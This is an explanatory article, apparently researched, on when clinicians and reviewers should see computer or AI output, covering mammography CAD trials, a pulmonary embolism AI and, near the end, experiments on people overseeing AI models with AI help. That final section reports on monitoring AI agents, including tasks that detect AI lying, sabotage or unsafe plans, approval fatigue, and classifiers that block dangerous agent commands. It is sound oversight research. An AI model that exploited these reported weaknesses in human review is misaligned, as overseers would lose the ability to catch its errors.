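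Some evidence suggests that radiologists search less well when they have CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible mass abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. The lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists is also consistent with this. But Obuchowski and colleagues' readers did no worse when they knew that marks were coming. Nobody has measured first readings in a working clinic. Doing so would mean recording the radiologist's opinion before the marks appear and comparing it with readings from a time when no marks were available.

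The remaining possibility is that CAD did help, and that differences between clinics or patients hid it. One such difference is easy to find in Lehman and colleagues' data. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 73% came about a year after the woman's previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. Cancers that have had only a year to grow are harder to see. In Fenton's first study, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year earlier and 88% for those screened about two years earlier. This alone could lower sensitivity with CAD by

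- (0.73 − 0.58) × (88 − 77) = 1.7 points

which is most of the 2-point gap that Lehman and colleagues found. Yet when they adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, along with age, race, year and region, the result hardly moved. The odds ratio for sensitivity is 0.83 from the raw counts and 0.81 after adjustment.

Unmeasured confounding is still possible. For instance, clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. All three studies drew on the same group of American registries, so they are not fully independent. But confounding would have to be strong to hide a gain of 20%. In Lehman and colleagues' study, the odds of finding a cancer with CAD were 0.99 times the odds without it, and the interval, from 0.84 to 1.15, excludes such a gain. A gain of a few per cent is possible but would be very hard to detect. Fenton's team calculated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity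 properly would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

### An AI for lung clots, followed for five years

Newer software logs when each alert appeared and what the radiologist did with it, records that the mammography studies lacked. Goldsmith-Pinkham used such logs to study an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

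When this AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious slice. Moving a scan up the queue helps only if nobody has opened it, but for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the case was open. So a tool designed partly for triage worked almost entirely as a check during or after the reading. Radiologists usually began their report as soon as they opened the scan, and they typically responded to an alert within four minutes. The logs don't record whether they had reached a conclusion by then. The alert was in effect a second read in some cases and a concurrent read in others.

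This is the clearest evidence in radiology of a gap between intended and actual timing. The speed of the software and the queue caused the gap, rather than any radiologist's choice. A reader study would have missed it because researchers decide when the output appears there.

The share of AI-detected clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, possibly because of learning or less careful checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that hospitals may also have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and legal claims.

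The overall rate of diagnosis offers a rough test. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share stayed constant, the fall in rejections should have added

- (0.30 − 0.12) × 10.7 = 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans

to a base of about 10. But radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards. So they do not seem to have started accepting large numbers of false alarms that they would once have turned down. Perhaps the AI raised fewer false alarms as time went on. The test is crude, however, because the mix of patients changed as well. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

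Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. Most of this gap follows from clots being uncommon, although Goldsmith-Pinkham takes it to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Out of every 100 scans, the AI reported a clot in 11 and no clot in 89. Radiologists rejected the AI's finding in 1.7 of the 11 and diagnosed a clot in 1.6 of the 89. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally frequent, but the first is a larger share because it comes from far fewer scans.

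Some radiologists hardly looked at the AI's evidence. The logs record how often each of them rested the cursor on the preview image before signing the report. Those who did so for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. Agreement was 91% among those who did so for 26% of alerts, and 81% among those who did so for 45%. The first group may have been ignoring the alerts, and the last group may have been finding reasons to reject them. If so, a hospital that monitors only agreement cannot tell careless use from careful use.

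To find out who was right, researchers need to know which patients had clots, and follow-up scans help a little. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's finding and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. The percentages suggest a group of only about 26 patients. These patients were also unusual, since most never had a second scan, and some of their clots may have formed after the first scan.

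Mortality was roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced, but the AI could have saved many lives, or caused some deaths, without a visible change in mortality. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive treatment. If the AI had led to treatment for one more patient in every 100 scanned, deaths within 30 days would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points, from 5.0% to 4.8%. With about 42,000 patients in each period, chance alone could shift the difference by 0.3 points in either direction. The later period also included the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected mortality.

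Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors plan to estimate the AI's effects from its staggered introduction across sites and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists. This would deal with much of the confounding, though randomised trials, such as CADET II and MASAI in breast screening, do so more directly. The planned study still wouldn't show what a radiologist thought before the alert appeared or, therefore, whether the alert changed a right answer or a wrong one. A hospital could find out by withholding the alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has entered a provisional judgement.

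## Trials of AI in breast screening programmes

Large prospective studies in England, Sweden and Germany have tested computer assistance in working breast screening programmes, on more than 600,000 women. One reader using older CAD found about as many cancers as two readers. With newer AI, programmes found between 4% and 29% more cancers than with ordinary double reading, and recall rates changed little. Each study showed radiologists the software's output at a different point in the reading process, but the studies differed in too many other ways for the results to show which point is best.

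### One reader with CAD against two readers

CADET II, an English trial led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace the usual two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results. The researchers recruited 31,057 women at three centres, and the main comparison covers the 28,204 whose films were read both ways. CADET II presumably used second reading, as Gilbert and colleagues did in their study of variable-size marks.

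Two readers found 199 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD, so CAD led to about 150 more recalls without finding more cancers.

The two arrangements missed different cancers. Together they found 227, according to NEJM Clinician, so

- both arrangements found: 199 + 198 − 227 = 170
- only the two readers found: 29
- only the reader with CAD found: 28

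The tumours found by only one arrangement did not differ significantly in pathology from those found only by the other, so there is no sign that either missed a more dangerous kind. Some of the disagreement was probably not due to CAD, since two pairs of human readers would also have missed different cancers.

CADET II is weaker evidence for CAD than the near-identical totals suggest. It had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it can't show what CAD added. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, which would be about 12 cancers in CADET II. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* gives a confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity that runs from 7.4 points worse with CAD to 6.6 points better, or from 17 fewer cancers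 to 15 more. That range includes a loss of 12 cancers, so the trial can't rule out that CAD added nothing to a single reader. The review also notes that all the readers had at least six years in the job and did more than 5,000 readings a year.

### A score before the reading and marks after it

MASAI was the first randomised trial of newer AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations that the AI, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those it scored 10.

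Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI group of the MASAI trial saw the AI's score before its marks. The score was visible in the worklist before they opened the case, and it stayed on the screen while they read. The marks, which the AI supplied only for scores of 8 or more, were hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on at the end of the reading.

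The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists. Lång and colleagues reasoned that a radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely will raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is fairly likely will miss less. This uses the prevalence effect on purpose. Results from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how much the score changes the odds:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
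|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist who opens a case with a score of 10 is no longer looking for something very rare. The low-score row is harder to interpret because radiologists knew the AI had given those cases low scores when they found the six cancers. They may have searched less carefully and missed others.

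### What MASAI found

Hernström and colleagues report the full results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for cancers found between screenings.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
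| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The 83 extra recalls included 76 women with cancer. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, most of them small, and 23 were in situ, nearly all of them DCIS. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, than the other group.

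Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

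Multiplying the rates by the number of women gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 65. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused problems. They also raise the AI group's sensitivity, which is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), while any equivalent cancers still undetected in the other group are left out of its calculation. The true gain in sensitivity could be larger than 6.7 points if those cancers matter, but if they don't, patients benefit less than that figure suggests. Results from the next screening round should help to resolve this.

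The AI flagged the most suspicious 1% or so of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so they did not simply follow the AI. Lång and colleagues conclude that access to the output did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the share of healthy women recalled did not rise. This is evidence about errors of commission, but errors of omission would show up as interval cancers among women with low scores, and a loss there could be hidden by gains among women with high scores.

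Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time. In MASAI, however, the AI group's lead in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this may reflect radiologists learning to work with the AI. The lead among the last 26,000 women works out at more than 50%, but only about 150 of the cancers found at screening were in these women, so the difference from the earlier women could easily be chance.

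### Alerts after a normal reading

The German study, PRAIM, also combined early output, the "normal" tag, with late output, the safety-net alert. It covered 461,818 women, all with two readers. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 3.74% with the AI and 3.83% without it.

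Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The consensus conference recalled 541 of these women, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. An alert that contradicts a finished reading can evidently still change it, whereas the veterinary radiologists hardly ever revised their answers. An alert is rarer than a flag on one of 33 findings, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read a case with high suspicion, compared with 30 seconds for cases that had neither a tag nor an alert.

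The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is too strong, since 152,970 of the women in the AI group also had a reader who did not use the AI and might have found the cancer. About 30% of the alert cancers were DCIS, and DCIS made up more than half of the study's overall gain. The estimated gain in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

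Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. If many of those women later develop cancer where the AI had flagged, the late alert was too easy to dismiss. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

The early tag unintentionally affected which examinations radiologists read with AI. They could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the cases tagged "normal" in it, then switched to their usual software for the rest for practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function at first. This made the comparison unfair, because the AI group contained a larger share of tagged examinations than the other group (59.4% compared with 53.3%).

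Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the readers and the tag. Without the correction, clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The correction matters even more for recalls, where the uncorrected rates were 4.45% with AI and 3.84% without. The researchers checked the method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that correctly found almost no effect. The study is still observational, and its evidence is less secure than MASAI's.

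The tag may also have helped keep recalls down by reassuring radiologists. They still sent 8,032 tagged examinations to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. A programme would have to decide whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the extra readings and recalls.

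### Output shown only to the panel

ScreenTrustCAD kept the AI's output from radiologists until they had finished their first readings. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI from Lunit judged each examination independently. If any of the three judged it abnormal, the examination went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see the AI's score and outlines.

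Because all three had judged every examination, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination would have sent to the panel and on to diagnosis:

| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%). Eisemann and colleagues report that this combination also led to 4% fewer recalls. Unusually, panels saw the AI's output for every case, including those that only radiologists had flagged, so the figure of 250 is not quite what a programme without AI would have found. Seeing the output could have led a panel to recall a woman it otherwise would not have, or not to recall one it otherwise would have.

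Keeping the first readings independent did not mean that panels treated the readers equally. A later analysis by Dembrower's team covers 54,991 of the women, and Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, reports the main results. Panels recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. For every 1,000 flagged examinations, that gives

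| Flagged by | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 142 | 5 |
| The AI only | 46 | 10 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 386 | 97 |

In the first two rows, only one of the three readers had called the case abnormal. Panels were three times as likely to recall the woman when that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, although the AI's lone flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Panels recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

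Panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. But these figures don't show how many more cancers panels would have found by recalling more of the AI's cases. The panels presumably picked out the most suspicious ones, and cancer could be much rarer among those they dismissed. Following up the women who weren't recalled would show whether it was. A panel may also have included the radiologist who had flagged the case and could explain why, while the AI provided only a score and an outline.

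An arrangement in Hungary kept both human readers and added AI as a further check. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, report that using AI to send extra cases to arbitration could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading. Several of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer. This check saves no work, but it can't make the first two readings worse unless readers become less careful because they know it is there.

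### Single reading in Korea and a larger trial in Britain

AI-STREAM took place in South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* reports that detection was significantly higher with AI. The result is relevant to countries such as the United States, where single reading is also usual. The European studies mostly tested whether AI can do part of a second reader's job, rather than what it adds to a single reader.

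The British trial EDITH comes closest to comparing early and late use of AI. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and Gilbert, who led CADET II, is one of its two chief investigators. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each centre will use one AI product and each clinic day will be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

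- Two people read the mammograms without AI.
- One person reads them, and the AI then looks for cancers that the person missed. The AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI goes first, and readers know its result. One person reads cases with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood. Cases with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration.

According to the registry, enrolment was planned to run from May 2026 to November 2028. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says each centre may begin with a short period in which two people read as usual but can also consider the AI's result, so that staff get used to the AI.

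The researchers will test whether each AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than ordinary double reading, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They could also compare the two AI arrangements with each other, and with 220,000 women in each group, they should be able to see a difference in detection of about 10%. This comparison would show the health service which arrangement to buy, but not that timing caused the difference, because the arrangements also differ in how many people read the suspicious cases and in which cases go to arbitration.

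### Why the results do not isolate timing

The same difficulty affects the finished studies. The table shows what readers saw, when they saw it, and the change in cancers found compared with two readers without AI.

| | Shown before or during the reading | Shown after a first judgement | Human first readers | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | probably nothing | marks | 1 | about the same |
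| MASAI | score | marks | 1 or 2 | +29% |
| PRAIM | "normal" tag | alert | 2 | +18% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI replacing one reader | nothing | score and outlines, at the panel | 1 | +4% |

The gap between MASAI's 29% and ScreenTrustCAD's 4% is only tentative evidence that radiologists should see AI output while they read. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the way MASAI brought AI into the reading may explain part of its larger gain, but they also mention that the studies used different software. For ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues set the AI's threshold at a level where, on older images, one radiologist with AI found only 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold would have sent more cancers to the panel, along with more false alarms. MASAI also kept two radiologists for the most suspicious cases, while this version of ScreenTrustCAD had only one.

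Even within MASAI, radiologists may have found the 76 extra cancers for several reasons. The early score may have made them more alert, the late marks may have shown them things they had overlooked, and the instruction to recall the top 1% may have lowered their threshold for recall. They may also have been less tired because they did fewer readings. The trial introduced these changes together, so it supports the arrangement as a whole. A hospital that copied only the early score, or only the marks, could not count on the same result.

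Reviews that pool such studies won't solve this problem, because they tend to group them by what the AI does rather than by when radiologists see its output. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* divides 13 publications into those in which AI acts as an independent reader, determines how many people read each image, or annotates the image. The annotation category doesn't separate annotations shown before the radiologist's first judgement from those shown after it.

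### A trial that varied only timing

A fair test would keep the software, its threshold, the number of readers and the rules for recall the same. Some readers would see the score and marks as soon as they opened the case. Others would first record whether they would recall the woman, then see the same output and decide whether to change their answer. The viewing software would have to enforce that order, since telling readers to look at the marks last did not protect them in Alberdi and colleagues' study.

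Such a trial would be enormous if each woman belonged to only one group. Suppose that the programme finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and that the better timing finds 5% more, or 0.3 per 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each group needs roughly

- 15.7 × 0.006 ÷ 0.0003² = about 1,050,000 women

Double reading offers a much cheaper design. Each woman already has two readers, so one could see the output from the start and the other only after a provisional judgement, with chance deciding which is which. As in CADET II, the comparison would then depend only on cancers that one reader found and the other missed. In CADET II there were 57 of these among 28,204 women, or about 2 per 1,000. With the same amount of disagreement, the whole trial needs roughly

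- 7.84 × 0.002 ÷ 0.0003² = about 174,000 women

That is fewer than half the number in PRAIM. Every woman's examination would still have two readers, and any case that either reader flagged would still go to the usual panel. The two readers must not see each other's answers, and the panel should not know which of them saw the output first. Radiologists could switch between the two timings from one session to the next, much as those in MASAI rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

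The researchers should also include some sessions without AI output, to check whether expecting help weakens the first search. They could also use the provisional judgements to count how often the AI output led a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they had already found.

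## Experiments in which people check AI output with AI help

People who check an AI model's work can also get help from a second AI, which points out possible faults in the model's answer, program or record of its actions. In experiments since 2022, people with this help have usually reported more faults, including some that did not exist. In some recent experiments, they also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people working alone. The help was nearly always available from the start, and none of these experiments randomised whether it came before or after the person's own judgement.

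### Why people need help with the checking

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters overlook a bug, training rewards the model for code that only looks right. People can also overlook bugs when a company uses a coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that such systems quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

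An adviser can help if confirming a fault is easier than finding it. A developer might need an hour to discover that a program opens a file it should not, but only a minute to confirm it once someone points to the line. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone.

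### More real faults, and more invented ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid reviewers to find faults in short summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms by a language model from the start and could copy any of them into their review. Reviewers with help found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

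Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had planted. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so quality barely fell, but the number of invalid criticisms still rose:

- without help: 0.62 valid criticisms per summary, and 0.62 ÷ 0.73 − 0.62 = 0.23 invalid
- with help: 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, and 0.96 ÷ 0.71 − 0.96 = 0.39 invalid

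In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code in ChatGPT's answers. They found that longer lists of criticisms caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CAD developers face the same trade-off between missed cancers and false marks when they set the threshold for marking a mammogram.

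CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did. Contractors who had its help started with its comments in their review form and could keep, edit or delete them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors therefore improved on the model mainly by removing some of its mistakes.

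McAleese and colleagues also tried something close to a safety-net alert. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers looked at "flawless" answers without a criticism, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The gap doesn't show how persuasive the criticism was, because CriticGPT had also selected which answers were reviewed again.

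### Which kinds of help mislead fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people and AI could check facts better together. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Trained raters had already classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI adviser searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

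The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of several people working alone was right on 80.6%. But people did better on the sentences where the AI was unsure, so the researchers gave them only those:

- sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less: 280
- accuracy on these: 60.5% for the AI and 71.3% for people
- extra sentences judged correctly: 280 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 30, or 1.6% of 1,918

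This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then gave separate groups, of about 72 people each, different parts of the adviser's output. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations only. No other form of help raised average accuracy significantly. With the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, people were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. Their average over all 280 sentences was 69.8%, which implies that on those the AI had judged wrongly they were right only about

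- (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395 = 45% of the time

compared with 61.5% without help. With quotations alone, the figure was 64.0%. Quotations seem to have given people something to check without telling them what to conclude.

Neither warnings that the output could be misleading nor a bonus for accurate ratings prevented this over-reliance. In another condition, the adviser argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. People did not over-rely on these paired arguments but did not benefit from them either. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped reading, since the display was twice as long as any other.

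In a further round, people who were shown quotations judged the low-confidence sentences, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But that round was open to people who had practised in earlier ones. In the final round, combined accuracy was 90.3% when practised people worked without help, so practice may explain at least half of the gain. Quotations no longer helped significantly in that round, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help.

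All this help appeared above the sentence from the start, and nobody recorded a judgement before seeing it. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about what to show, but little about when to show it.

### When the adviser is wrong

Two experiments from 2026 extended this work to harder and more varied tasks. Jain led both, so they are not fully independent of the DeepMind study. Many of their questions test knowledge or reasoning, but some are about whether an AI model is lying, sabotaging its task or planning something unsafe.

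Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist training. Dividing questions between the people and the AI by confidence hardly improved accuracy. On 952 test questions, the combination was right on 69.3% and the AI alone on 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence often failed to identify those questions. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

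The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong because the help did not make people less accurate where the AI was wrong. But it evidently did little to make the AI's errors easier to spot.

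Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a clear loss. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some people had no help, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and some worked through smaller parts of the task that Gemini had already mostly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

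Without help, people were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. With Sonnet's candidate answers, people were right on 61.7%. That small change hides two larger ones. On questions that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, and on those it got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 100 questions, this amounts to

- correct answers gained where Sonnet was right: 65.3 × 0.073 = 4.8
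- correct answers lost where Sonnet was wrong: 34.7 × (0.367 − 0.206) = 5.6

The loss matters more for oversight than these totals suggest. An organisation that already has Sonnet's answer gains from a person's review only when the person corrects that answer, and the share of questions on which a person could do so fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

The table compares how much different kinds of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

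| Help shown from the start | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | +8 | +3 (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations, reasoning and verdict | +15 | about −16 |
| Xu and colleagues: two likeliest answers | +17 | +5 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues: up to three candidate answers | +7 | −16 |
| Shi and colleagues: smaller parts, mostly filled in | +12 | −14 |

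The rows are not a ranking. The figures from Jain and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues cover only cases where the AI was unsure, while those from Shi and colleagues cover all cases. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of people may have contributed to the results. On two sets of questions, the AI that supplied the standalone answers could search the web, but the AI that helped people could not. This may explain why people's accuracy fell by 26 points with candidate answers on one of those sets.

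Offering alternatives did little to protect people from the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence. On a test of detecting lies by AI models, the AI's first choice was sometimes wrong when another candidate was right. In those cases, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random. Presumably the AI gave the most persuasive reasons for its first choice.

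In the test closest to everyday oversight, people judged whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe or unsafe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the filled-in parts. With help, they also correctly judged more of the safe plans to be safe, so some of the change may reflect a greater willingness to call plans safe, much as marks can change a radiologist's threshold for recall.

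### Reviewers look where the adviser points

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's program and comments on its faults before the team accepts it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews. Some reviews started from a review by GPT-4 and others started without one. Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the faults it reported in their own reviews, and they mostly commented on the places it had named. They reported a larger number of minor faults than developers working alone, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

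In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a starting review that listed every planted fault and told them an AI had written it. Even this review did not save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive because reviewers overlook faults elsewhere. This slightly overstates the result, because the developers did not find fewer serious faults. But the change in their attention resembles the narrower search that Gommers and colleagues recorded in radiologists.

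Reading the same AI critique may also make reviewers' scores more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, and closer scores are not necessarily better, but an editor would learn less from them about where reviewers disagree.

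In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reports that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. These reactions do not measure how many faults the developers would have found alone or how many they now miss. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as one of the new risks.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user then oversees it one action at a time, usually without an adviser. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many such requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

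According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, but they may do so because a plan is unhelpful rather than dangerous.

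Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), and an AI classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline could be due to boredom or to the prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another.

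The testers would have added little to the classifier as a second check:

- commands the classifier missed: 1,053 − 937 = 116
- of these, commands that testers blocked: 6, or 5%
- commands blocked by either: 943, or 89.6%

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. They also had no help in deciding on each request. The experiment therefore shows how poorly people can do alone, but it did not test whether an adviser's warning would have improved their decisions.

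Companies have responded mostly by asking people for approval less often. In Anthropic's auto mode, now the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams, a classifier judges each action, and the user may get a question when it blocks one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the limits set for the coding agent.

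Like triage in radiology, this may leave people more attention for the remaining requests, but they also review those requests knowing that an AI has objected to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The recommendation is reasonable if they review a few important actions carefully, which is a different task from answering dozens of requests a day.

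### Nobody has isolated the effect of timing

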